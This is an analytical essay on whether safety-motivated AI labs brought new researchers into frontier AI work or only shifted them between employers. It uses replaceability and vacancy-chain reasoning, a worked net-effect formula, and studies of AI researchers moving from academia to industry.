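# Did safety-motivated AI labs bring new researchers to the frontier, or only move them between employers?

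## What does it mean to ask whether frontier researchers were replaceable?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable general AI systems. The founders of all three gave the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for building it themselves. Critics answer that a new lab adds to the effort to build advanced AI and brings the dangers closer, whatever its founders intend. A common defence is that the same people would have done the same work elsewhere.

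Frontier research is work that directly advances the most capable general AI systems of its time. A lab brings a new researcher to the frontier when it hires someone who would not otherwise have done this research, whether that person comes from a university or from work outside AI. If the recruit would have done similar frontier research for another employer, the lab has only moved them between employers.

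Ilya Sutskever's career shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lab brought a researcher to the frontier or only moved him between employers. As a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, he worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky on a large neural network that recognised images far better than any earlier program. The three formed a start-up, Google bought it within months, and Sutskever joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. In 2015 he left for OpenAI, turning down $6 million a year from Google, according to *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026). In the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, he said the decision was "extremely difficult" because he was very happy at Google Brain and "would be taking no risk by staying".

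Taken alone, Ilya Sutskever's move from Google to OpenAI only shifted a frontier researcher between employers. Elon Musk, who recruited him, recalled that his main rival for the hire was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, by then part of Google, so both sides were offering frontier research. But *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk also called the hire "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". If Musk was right, hiring a man who would have done frontier research anyway made possible a lab that could then hire people who would not have. The move also left a vacancy at Google, which the company might or might not have filled.

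Each of these points depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a given lab had not existed or had not made a given hire. Nobody can observe this. An employment record shows a person's last job, which is evidence, but not proof, of what they would have done next.

### The labs

Five research groups matter most to the question.

- 2010: DeepMind. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as an independent company, as Hassabis wrote in DeepMind (2019), and Google bought it in 2014. Their plan, he told the Stanford audience in McDowell (2026), was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.
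- 2011: Google Brain. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado, Andrew Ng and other engineers started it inside Google, with the aim of making machines intelligent and improving people's lives.
- 2013: Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. Facebook, now Meta, hired the New York University professor Yann LeCun to direct it. He gave its long-term goal as "major advances in Artificial Intelligence", in a post that Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced.
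- 2015: OpenAI. Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired what began as a non-profit, with the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", in the words of OpenAI (2015). Musk supplied most of the early money, about $38 million. By April 2026 OpenAI was a commercial venture worth $852 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.
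- 2021: Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found it, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, as AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter alongside profit. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) promised large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

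Google Brain and FAIR are industry labs, meaning research groups inside a larger company. Their founders, unlike those of the other three labs, did not give the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them. People dispute whether giving that reason makes the other three "safety-motivated".

DeepMind is the least obvious fit for the label "safety-motivated". Hassabis's pitch, as he recalls it, had two steps, and neither was about danger. His co-founders provide better evidence of a safety motive. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" in an interview from the company's first years. Suleyman said in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google.

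OpenAI's founders wrote more about benefit than about danger, though they said that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted their statement on the day of the launch, with the aim of spreading AI as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's own site omits "safely", so the original wording is uncertain. Three weeks before the launch, Altman told Musk in an email that OpenAI later published that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Yet when Sutskever described the lab's research goals in his Toronto interview, he put robotics and general problem-solving first and called safety "slightly longer-term".

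Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and at the trial in 2026 the two sides disputed the founders' motives. Musk's lawyer described a charity devoted to "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had really cared about beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both sides had a great deal of money at stake and were describing events a decade old, so the documents of 2015 are the better guide to what the founders were telling recruits.

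Anthropic's founders also wanted from the start both to advance the frontier and to make it safer. Dario Amodei's stated goal in 2021 was to make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable". The Financial Times, which Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, traced the split from OpenAI to differences over direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it was presenting itself to investors as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, and wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

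From here on, "safety-motivated" refers to founders' stated reasons and implies nothing about their sincerity or later conduct. We can count researchers without settling those questions. We use stated reasons because a recruit weighing an offer in 2015 knew what the founders said but could only guess at what they privately wanted.

### What a recruit might have done instead

A researcher who joined one of these labs might otherwise have done similar work at another lab, done research at a university, worked outside AI, or started the same frontier work some years later.

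Sutskever is a clear example of a researcher doing similar work at another lab. Researchers were already moving between labs before OpenAI existed. For example, Mark Zuckerberg hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain before he approached LeCun, according to Columbia University's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*.

A researcher who would otherwise have stayed at a university might or might not have worked at the frontier, partly because universities' place in frontier research changed. In 2012, when Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Hinton built their image-recognition system, the frontier was in a Toronto computer science department. By 2021, Anthropic was raising $124 million for what it called "computationally-intensive research", far more than an ordinary department's budget. A researcher who stayed at her university could therefore have been at the frontier in 2012 but well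 behind it in 2021. Some people also held university and company roles at the same time. LeCun kept a part-time professorship while he directed FAIR, and the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio was an adviser to OpenAI at its launch.

A university post does not show that its holder would have stayed in academia. *Are you an expert in machine learning*, an article in The Conversation, reports that Facebook chose the sites of its AI labs to make it easy for leading researchers to move, and that LeCun's new office was only a couple of blocks from his old one. If OpenAI had never approached an academic, Facebook might well have. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that if DeepMind had not worked out, he would have found a way to do the work "in academia or wherever". That is good evidence of his determination, but much weaker evidence that he would have reached the frontier from a university, because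 he was speaking sixteen years later and DeepMind had succeeded.

People most often forget the alternative of work outside AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had held the same job at Stripe, a payments company. Suleyman had helped to start a telephone helpline and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London before he co-founded DeepMind. Frontier labs need engineers and managers as well as scientists, and can hire them from organizations that have never published machine learning research. Here too, a person's last job is only a clue to what they would otherwise have done. Brockman had already left Stripe, and as a gifted programmer interested in AI, he could have gone to Google.

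The remaining case is the recruit who would have reached the frontier anyway, but later. Suleyman remarked in his 80,000 Hours interview that the average doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher "may well go to a commercial lab" within a couple of years. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk emailed the founding team and urged them to look at brilliant people who had not finished their degrees: "Better to have them join before they achieve a breakthrough." If a student joined OpenAI in 2016 who would otherwise have finished a doctorate and joined Google in 2019, OpenAI added three years of that person's frontier work, not a whole career.

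Arguments about the labs usually say that the recruits either came from academia or moved from other employers. Brockman came from outside AI, and leaving out people like him may make the labs look less important than they were. Counting a student who was a few years from an industry job as a full gain from academia makes the labs look more important than they were, because most of that student's career would have happened anyway. These errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because the number of recruits from outside AI is unrelated to the number of such students.

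### The person, the post and the lab

"They were replaceable" can refer to individual researchers, their posts, or a whole lab. Strictly, a researcher is replaceable to the extent that the next available candidate would have produced the same result in the same post. Claims that a post or a lab was replaceable need different evidence.

| Claim | What it would mean for Sutskever and OpenAI | Evidence that bears on it |
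|---|---|---|
| The person was replaceable | The next candidate for research director would have achieved the same results | What happens to a team's output after a leading scientist leaves or dies |
| The post was replaceable | Had OpenAI never created the job, another employer would have paid for equivalent work | Outside offers, headcounts, and backfill, meaning whether the old employer hires a successor |
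| The lab was replaceable | Had OpenAI never existed, other organisations would have done its research at about the same time | Rival projects already under way, and the pace of work at other labs |

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Musk's remark about the linchpin is a claim that OpenAI could not have replaced Sutskever. Even if he was right, frontier AI as a whole may not have gained from the move, because a man whom OpenAI could not replace was presumably hard for Google to replace too. The harder he was to replace, the more Google lost, so any estimate of the net effect has to include what happened to the job he left as well as the one he took. By contrast, if OpenAI created a post that no other company would have paid for and filled it with someone from outside AI, the frontier gained a worker, even if fifty others could have done the job just as well.

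The early evidence suggests that there were plenty of jobs and few people to fill them. Meta (2023) recalled that competition for researchers was already "fierce" in 2013 and that Zuckerberg went in person to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to recruit. For a researcher whom several companies wanted, one more vacancy changed little except the choice of employer. This is much weaker evidence about junior engineers, whom chief executives were not recruiting in person.

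Claims about whether a whole lab was replaceable usually come from the people who run it. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Suleyman made a similar argument in 2023 about Inflection, the AI company he had started the year before: "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed." Both may have been right, but each was arguing for his own project, and neither offered evidence about hiring. A lab can also matter without bringing anyone new to the frontier. Daniela Amodei said that she and her colleagues wanted to "get that group together" for one focused research bet. If the bet produced work that OpenAI would not have done, Anthropic was hard to replace even though most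 of its founding team was already at the frontier.

Anyone who uses a counterfactual has to specify what it removes. Without Sutskever, OpenAI would have appointed somebody else, and his effect is the difference between the two. Without OpenAI, all its posts disappear together and every recruit needs another job. Removing DeepMind may have a larger effect still. Musk says he pressed for OpenAI because Google had bought DeepMind and employed "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world". The figure is his guess, and he tends to present himself as the prime mover, but if his account is even roughly right, a history without DeepMind might contain no OpenAI, and so no group of OpenAI employees to leave and found Anthropic. Those employees appear only to have changed employers if the counterfactual keeps OpenAI, but without it some of them might never have reached the frontier.

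## How is the net effect of hiring a researcher calculated?

The usual method comes from writing about career choice, where the standard example is a surgeon. The blog post *Replaceability* describes a hypothetical surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from the age of 25 to 70, about 4,000 in all. If she retires at 47, her colleagues cover for her until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the roughly 2,000 patients she would have treated. By staying on, she would therefore have saved far fewer than 2,000 additional lives.

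According to the replaceability argument, a person's effect in a job is what she achieves minus what would have happened if she had not taken it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next applicant would have saved nine, so her net effect is one life a week. He applied the same reasoning to harm, arguing that an engineer at a petrochemical company worsens climate change only if her work leads to more emissions than her replacement's would have.

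In MacAskill's example, an engineer takes a job that would exist whoever filled it. People who defend the safety-motivated labs say instead that the researcher would have done the work whoever employed her.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, helped to popularise the replaceability argument and in 2015 partly took it back. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he gave three reasons to put less weight on it. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty, the person hired may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up may do something else valuable. Todd added that half of a large harm is still large, so "someone else would do it" doesn't excuse taking a harmful job without an estimate of how much of the harm someone else would do. He said 80,000 Hours had been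 mistaken to use replaceability early on as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He also apologised for being slow to clarify its views, which may have discouraged some people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations.

In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd later expressed the idea as a ratio of a worker's true effect to her apparent one. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but adds only ten survivors has a ratio of 0.1. Todd guessed that the average effect of supply and demand was 0.5, a figure his colleague Arden Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". He thinks the correction is much larger for doctors, because medical schools have a fixed number of places and other surgeons would do the crucial operations. In EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), he estimated that a British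 doctor saves about one additional life per ten years of work, give or take a factor of ten.

### Which comparison to make

MacAskill's charity worker saves only one extra life a week if her replacement would otherwise have saved nobody. Usually the replacement would have had another job, and taking her out of it loses the good she would have done there.

Suppose three hospitals each need a surgeon, and the four candidates would save 10, 9, 7 and 4 patients a month. The hospitals hire the best three, who save 26 between them. If the best candidate had never trained, the hospitals would have hired the other three, who would have saved 20. There are at least four ways to state what the best surgeon contributes.

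| Definition | Calculation | Patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| Her direct output | 10 | 10 |
| Her output minus the next candidate's | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| Her output minus that of the weakest person who would get in without her | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| Everyone's output with her minus everyone's output without her | 26 − 20 | 6 |

The last definition is the one that matters, but using it requires knowing what everyone would have done if the hire had not happened. The definition above it comes from baseball, where analysts compare a player with the substitute the team would otherwise call up. It gives the right answer here only because the three jobs are equally important and the fourth candidate would otherwise have saved nobody. If he would have saved three patients a month as a family doctor, the best surgeon's contribution is 9, because her presence lets him keep doing that work. The formula therefore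 has to account for what each replacement would have done otherwise.

*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) uses the term "Simple Analysis" for comparing a worker only with the next candidate. This comparison leaves out the chain of further replacements. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes such a chain among charities. A software developer takes a job at Charity A, the runner-up goes to Charity B instead, and the weaker developer whom B would have hired goes to Charity C.

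When a new lab hires a researcher from another employer, it leaves a vacancy that can lead to further moves. The sociologist Harrison White developed this idea, called a vacancy chain, in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). If a researcher leaves Google for OpenAI, Google may recruit from a third lab, which then has a vacancy of its own. The chain ends when an employer hires someone from outside frontier research or leaves the post empty. A new organisation can therefore change the careers of people who never work for it. In *The Ecological Dynamics of Careers*, Cohen found general support for this effect in one industry's job moves.

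### The formula

The net effect of a lab's hiring on frontier research is the sum of a direct gain and a backfill gain:

> **Net effect** = sum over hires of (output at the new lab − output otherwise) + sum over vacated frontier posts of [chance of backfill × (replacement's output − what the replacement would have produced otherwise)]

- *Output at the new lab* is the frontier research that a recruit does there over some fixed period, such as a year.
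- *Output otherwise* is the frontier research that the same person would have done in the same period without the new lab. For a student who would have joined Google three years later, it is low for three years and high after that.
- A *vacated frontier post* is a frontier job at another employer that the recruit left or would have taken.
- *Chance of backfill* is the probability that this employer responds by hiring someone whom it would not otherwise have hired.
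- *Replacement's output* is the frontier research that the new person does in the vacated post. What the replacement would have produced otherwise is the frontier research lost when she leaves her own previous work.

The formula includes only one step of the vacancy chain. If Google replaces its departed researcher with someone from a third lab, the formula counts the replacement's move but not the vacancy it leaves at the third lab.

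### A worked example

Take an invented lab that hires 100 people, each of whom produces 1 unit of frontier research a year.

| What the recruits would have done otherwise | People | Output otherwise, each | Gain, each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at rival labs | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked at universities | 30 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Worked outside AI | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The direct gain is 44 units, although the lab's own output is 100. If the rivals fill 60 per cent of the 50 posts they lost, they hire 30 people. If each of them produces 0.8 units there and would have produced 0.2 in their old job, the 30 add 0.6 each, or 18 in all, and the net effect rises to 62.

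Now suppose all 100 recruits come from rivals. From their employment records, the lab would appear only to have moved people between employers. Without backfill, the net effect is zero. With the same 60 per cent backfill, however, the rivals hire 60 new people and the net effect is 36. The frontier workforce has grown by 60 people, but a count of where the lab's recruits came from would miss them all because none of them works at the new lab.

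This result depends on rivals having more suitable candidates than posts. Todd pointed out in the 2020 conversation that an employer in a fast-growing field may hire everyone who meets its standard and still want more. A rival in that position would have hired the "replacement" even if the researcher had stayed, so the correct chance of backfill is zero. The competition for leading researchers in 2013 suggests that the big companies were in this position at the top of the market, though they may well have been turning away capable junior engineers at the same time.

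Employers generally replace most people who leave. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, used a German survey of 7,500 to 15,000 workplaces a year and found that 56 per cent of vacancies were for jobs that someone had left. At West German workplaces with at least 50 staff, each additional resignation was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires, nearly all within the same year. Elsby, Michaels and colleagues (2022), in *Vacancy Chains*, found that American workplaces often keep exactly the same number of staff for years while people come and go. They estimate that replacement hiring makes up 45 per cent of all hiring, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Propagation of Vacancy Chains and Their Impact on Labor Market Dynamics*. They suggest that employers replace people who leave because restarting an abandoned position costs much more than filling an existing one.

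If we use the German range instead of 60 per cent, the net effect in the first example is between 66 and 74. That is probably too high for senior AI researchers, since most of those workplaces were not looking for such rare skills, and the figures count a resignation and a hire equally even if the new person is much less able. A company might also fill the vacancy but cancel another post it had planned. Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 studies of this kind of crowding out and found little of it in the short run.

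Supply and demand provide a rough check on the example. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* says that between zero and one jobs are created when one more person becomes willing to work in a field. The number is one half if workers and employers respond equally to changes in pay, about zero where licences cap the number of jobs, and close to one in highly specialised fields where employers cannot find enough people.

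A new lab adds posts rather than willing workers, so the textbook diagram has to be applied in reverse. Let *s* be the number of people who enter the field when pay rises slightly, and *d* the number of posts that employers cut in response to the same rise. Each new post then adds *s* / (*s* + *d*) workers to the field. In the first example, 100 new posts brought 80 people into frontier research, 50 at the new lab and 30 at its rivals, which would require *s* to be four times *d*. In a highly specialised field, where an extra willing worker adds nearly a whole job, an extra post adds almost no workers because employers are bidding for the same few people. The example is therefore optimistic unless a fair number of outsiders could do the work and would come for the pay or the mission.

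### Which assumptions matter most

Starting from the first example, with its net effect of 62, the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recruit's output at the new lab | 1 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 42 or 82 |
| Recruits who would have been at rivals* | 50 | 80 or 20 | 46 or 78 |
| Output of recruits had they stayed at universities | 0.2 | 1 or 0 | 38 or 68 |
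| Chance of backfill | 60% | 0% or 100% | 44 or 74 |
| Replacement's output | 0.8 | 0.5 or 1 | 53 or 68 |
| What the replacement would have produced otherwise | 0.2 | 0.8 or 0 | 44 or 68 |

*\*The other recruits stay in the same proportions, three from universities to two from outside AI.*

The result depends most on how productive people are assumed to be at the new lab, because that assumption applies to all 100 of them. Changing their productivity by a fifth moves the result by 20 units, more than the whole backfill gain. Productivity is also very hard to measure. Researchers might do more at a new lab because they can concentrate on one project, or less because they spend the first year setting up the lab. Treating a move between labs as having no direct effect means assuming that a researcher is exactly as productive at both.

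The table changes one number at a time, but two of the numbers are linked if rivals find their replacements at universities. The productivity of university researchers then affects both the direct gain and the backfill gain. If it is 0 in both places, the net effect is 74. If it is 1, meaning that a university researcher does as much frontier work as one at a lab, the net effect is 14. The backfill gain is then negative, because rivals are hiring people who would have done slightly more where they were. No single row of the table changes the net effect this much. Universities were at the frontier in 2012 and had mostly fallen behind by 2021, so the same pattern of recruitment probably added much less in DeepMind's early years than in Anthropic's.

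How good a replacement is depends partly on who is hiring. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of recruitment in which the employers that pay most and judge candidates best get every applicant they want, and the others choose from those who are left. Google could probably find a good successor for most of the people it lost, but a poorer lab, or the university that successor left, might not be able to do the same.

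Stopping after one step of the chain matters less. Suppose that half of the replacements come from third labs, where they would have produced the same 0.8. The formula counts no gain from those people, so the net effect falls from 62 to 53. If the third labs also fill 60 per cent of their vacancies, taking half of those hires from other labs, and this pattern continues down the chain, the net effect is about 57. The one-step formula is too low in this case, but the error is smaller than the uncertainty in most of its terms.

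### When a few people produce most of the results

The example gives every recruit the same output, which is unlikely in real research. Suppose ten of the 100 recruits produce 5.5 units each and the other 90 produce 0.5 each, so the total is still 100. As before, 50 recruits would have been at rivals, 30 at universities and 20 outside AI. Those at universities would have produced a fifth as much there, and rivals fill 60 per cent of the vacated posts. The replacements are all ordinary researchers, who each produce 0.4 units in their new posts instead of 0.1.

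| Where the ten most productive recruits would have been | Direct gain | Backfill gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in proportion: five at rivals, three at universities, two outside AI | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| All at rivals | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| All at universities | 62 | 9 | 71 |

Averages can therefore mislead by a large margin. These three labs would have identical staff statistics, yet the net effect of one is more than twice that of another. Averages don't distort the direct gain if the best researchers come from the same places as everyone else, but there is reason to doubt that they do. The most productive researchers are also the ones rival labs most want, as Google and OpenAI both wanted Ilya Sutskever. If that is the general pattern, a headcount overstates a new lab's importance.

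When a rival loses a leading researcher, the size of the loss depends on how much better that researcher is than the next candidate. Robert Wiblin simulated this gap in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). When he drew applicants' ability from a normal distribution, or bell curve, the gap between the best two shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations. When he used a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, as with income, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so the best applicant became harder to replace. The gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the top two.

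Wiblin was unsure which distribution fits real jobs, though he suspected wide differences at the top of academic research. He also noted that employers misjudge applicants, which narrows the real gap between the people they hire and those they reject. His result is still a good reason to use different backfill assumptions for different staff. A lab may have to replace its research director with someone much weaker, but it can probably replace one of fifty engineers with someone nearly as good.

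A leading researcher can also change what other people produce, by choosing the right project or attracting good colleagues. If Musk was right that Sutskever was OpenAI's linchpin, the estimate of his effect should include some of what his colleagues produced there, as well as any fall in the output of the colleagues he left at Google. The formula can include both if "output" covers a person's influence on the rest of the team, but employment records don't show that influence.

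## Were AI researchers leaving universities anyway?

In the worked example, 30 of the new lab's 100 recruits would otherwise have worked at universities, and they account for 24 of the 44 units of direct gain. If companies were already hiring AI researchers away from universities, some of those 30 would soon have taken a frontier job elsewhere, and the lab would have added less than the example suggests.

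AI researchers were moving to companies long before OpenAI opened in December 2015. But the large studies of this shift sort people into "academia" and "industry", and industry includes banks, hospitals and thousands of companies that do no frontier research. The studies are good evidence that a recruit might have left her university anyway, though much weaker evidence about where she would have gone.

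### The shift in American job records

Most studies of researchers' careers identify a person's employer from the affiliation on their latest paper, so they lose track of anyone who stops publishing, as many people do when they join a company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by linking papers to the US Census Bureau's job records.

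The study took each author's name and institution from a database of academic papers and searched the Census Bureau's records for people of that name within 50 miles of the institution. If several people matched, it looked for one who had held a job at that institution within two years of the paper's publication. This method identified the author in 63 per cent of cases. The study counted authors as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision or data science. The resulting data cover the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

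The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The counts for each half-decade show roughly when the change happened.

| Half-decade | In industry | In academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 48% |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 53% |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 59% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 65% |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 65% |

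*The shares follow from the rounded counts. People who worked in both sectors within a half-decade appear in both columns.*

About 11 of the 17 percentage points came before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI cannot have started the shift. The table also shows that the number of AI researchers at universities tripled. The field was growing very fast, and most of the growth was at companies.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later. In 2021, researchers under 40 left at a rate of 6.6 per cent, six times the rate of their older colleagues. Many of the younger people who left were probably finishing a degree, because doctoral students with paid teaching or research posts count as academics in the data. Departures of professors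 were much rarer. Gofman and Jin counted 211 from AI faculties in North America between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

OpenAI was too small to change these rates much, so the national trend would look almost the same whether its academic recruits all left universities because of it or would all have left anyway. With 11,000 academic AI researchers in the data, an exit rate of 2.2 to 3.4 per cent means at most 240 to 370 people a year. Hiring ten of them in one year would have raised the rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

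Akcigit and colleagues also compared moves to "incumbents", meaning firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, with moves to all other firms. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves to incumbents rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms, a group that includes OpenAI, stayed at 2.6 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues connect the increase to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, and large technology companies had plenty of both.

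The age limit may account for part of the jump, though. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, so a researcher who joined it in 2016 counts as moving to a young firm, while one who joined in 2019 counts as moving to an incumbent. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the data.

The pay gap between industry and universities also widened. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. At universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The threshold for the best-paid tenth more than doubled in industry, to $517,300, but barely changed at universities, where it reached $185,700. These figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so they probably understate what companies offered.

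### Where new graduates went

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to online professional profiles, which gave them about 150,000 careers worldwide. A little under half of these people had lived or worked in the United States. For each graduating year, they recorded where people worked three years after their last degree, by which time many had settled into a job.

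| Job three years after a PhD | 2005 graduates | 2020 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 61% | 47% |
| — of which tenure-track posts | 26% | 15% |
| Industry | 39% | 53% |
| — of which six large technology firms | 5% | 11% |
| — of which all other employers | 34% | 42% |

*The last row is the difference between the two above it.*

The six "top firms" in Miserocchi and colleagues' analysis are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Their share doubled, but other employers accounted for more than half of the shift into industry. The move from tenure-track posts to the six firms was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 leading departments, so universities were not just losing their weaker students.

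The change was larger among people with doctorates in AI itself. In 2011, 40.9 per cent of them went to industry and 41.6 per cent to academia, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). By 2022, 70.7 per cent went to industry and 20 per cent to academia.

Some of these graduates may have had no academic job available to them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that AI experts were still interested in academic careers and that universities' own hiring caused the shortage of AI professors, according to an article reposted by CompTIA, a trade association. If that is right, the realistic alternative to a frontier lab was often another company. A professor who left would also have made room for someone who wanted the post, which reduces the university's loss but does not change how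 much frontier research the professor would have done by staying.

### Which researchers companies wanted

A new frontier lab recruits selectively, so it matters whether the researchers it wanted were more likely than others to leave universities. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues studied about 60,000 AI researchers whose papers they could follow for at least five years, and found that 8% had moved from academia to industry. The researchers most likely to move were early in their careers, highly cited and working on deep learning.

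Their estimates imply that a researcher who published on deep learning was about 76 per cent more likely to move in a given year than a similar researcher who did not. The difference shrank to 19 per cent once they also allowed for citations, publications and professional contacts, so much of the apparent effect of deep learning came from its researchers' prominence. A researcher with twice as many citations as another was about 30 per cent more likely to leave.

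A quarter of job moves from the five top-ranked universities led to industry. Google was the most common destination, and its share of moves from leading universities grew quickly after 2015, as did Facebook's. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues, again found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions moved most.

OpenAI was looking for the same kind of person, which makes it more likely that its academic recruits would otherwise have gone to Google or Facebook. But these patterns could have arisen because companies sought out the best AI researchers, or because people who already wanted a company job chose to work on deep learning. Only the first explanation implies that a talented student with no plan to leave academia was likely to receive offers.

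Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. ICLR publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Near the borderline, the decision depends heavily on who reviews the paper. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. Some authors therefore get a publication while others with equally good papers do not.

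The comparison had four steps.

1. Miserocchi and colleagues took people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and left out anyone who had worked at one of the six firms the year before. The main estimates use about 5,700 people, whom they followed from five years before the conference to three years after.
2. They estimated each person's chance of acceptance from the referees' scores, the number of co-authors, and the person's age, sex, education, publications and previous jobs.
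3. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. Before weighting, the score a rejected paper received most often was 4.0 on average, against 6.3 for an accepted paper. After weighting it was 6.3 for both, just above the "marginally accept" score of 6.
4. They compared how the share of each group working at the six firms changed after the conference. If the two groups would otherwise have had similar careers, the difference is the effect of the publication.

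Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of working at one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Without the weighting, the average effect was 2.4 points. The increase was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, reaching 9.4 points by the third year, and was about 2 points for other academics. Even with the weighting, accepted papers had average scores 0.4 points higher, so better work may explain a little of the effect.

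The result is good evidence that large companies were competing for AI researchers, especially at the start of their careers. A student with strong enough publications to interest OpenAI in 2018 had probably interested other companies too. But having one paper accepted changed the destination of only about one author in twenty, and most authors with accepted papers never joined any of the six firms.

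The effect also differed between men and women. Acceptance made male students and postdocs more likely to work at the six firms but no more likely to get tenure-track posts. Among female students and postdocs, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 points in the first two years and had no lasting effect on jobs at the six firms. Because acceptance led some people to companies and others to universities, a field-wide trend cannot show which way a particular recruit would have gone.

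### What researchers produced after leaving

The net-effect formula also requires an estimate of how much frontier research someone does at a company compared with a university. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from universities to industry with people who moved between universities, because both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs. Three years later, the people in industry were publishing 64 per cent fewer papers and obtaining 530 per cent more patents, relative to the comparison group. The percentage increase in patents is so large because patents were rare to begin with. Applied to the averages before the move, the changes amount to about 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year. Earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to the comparison group.

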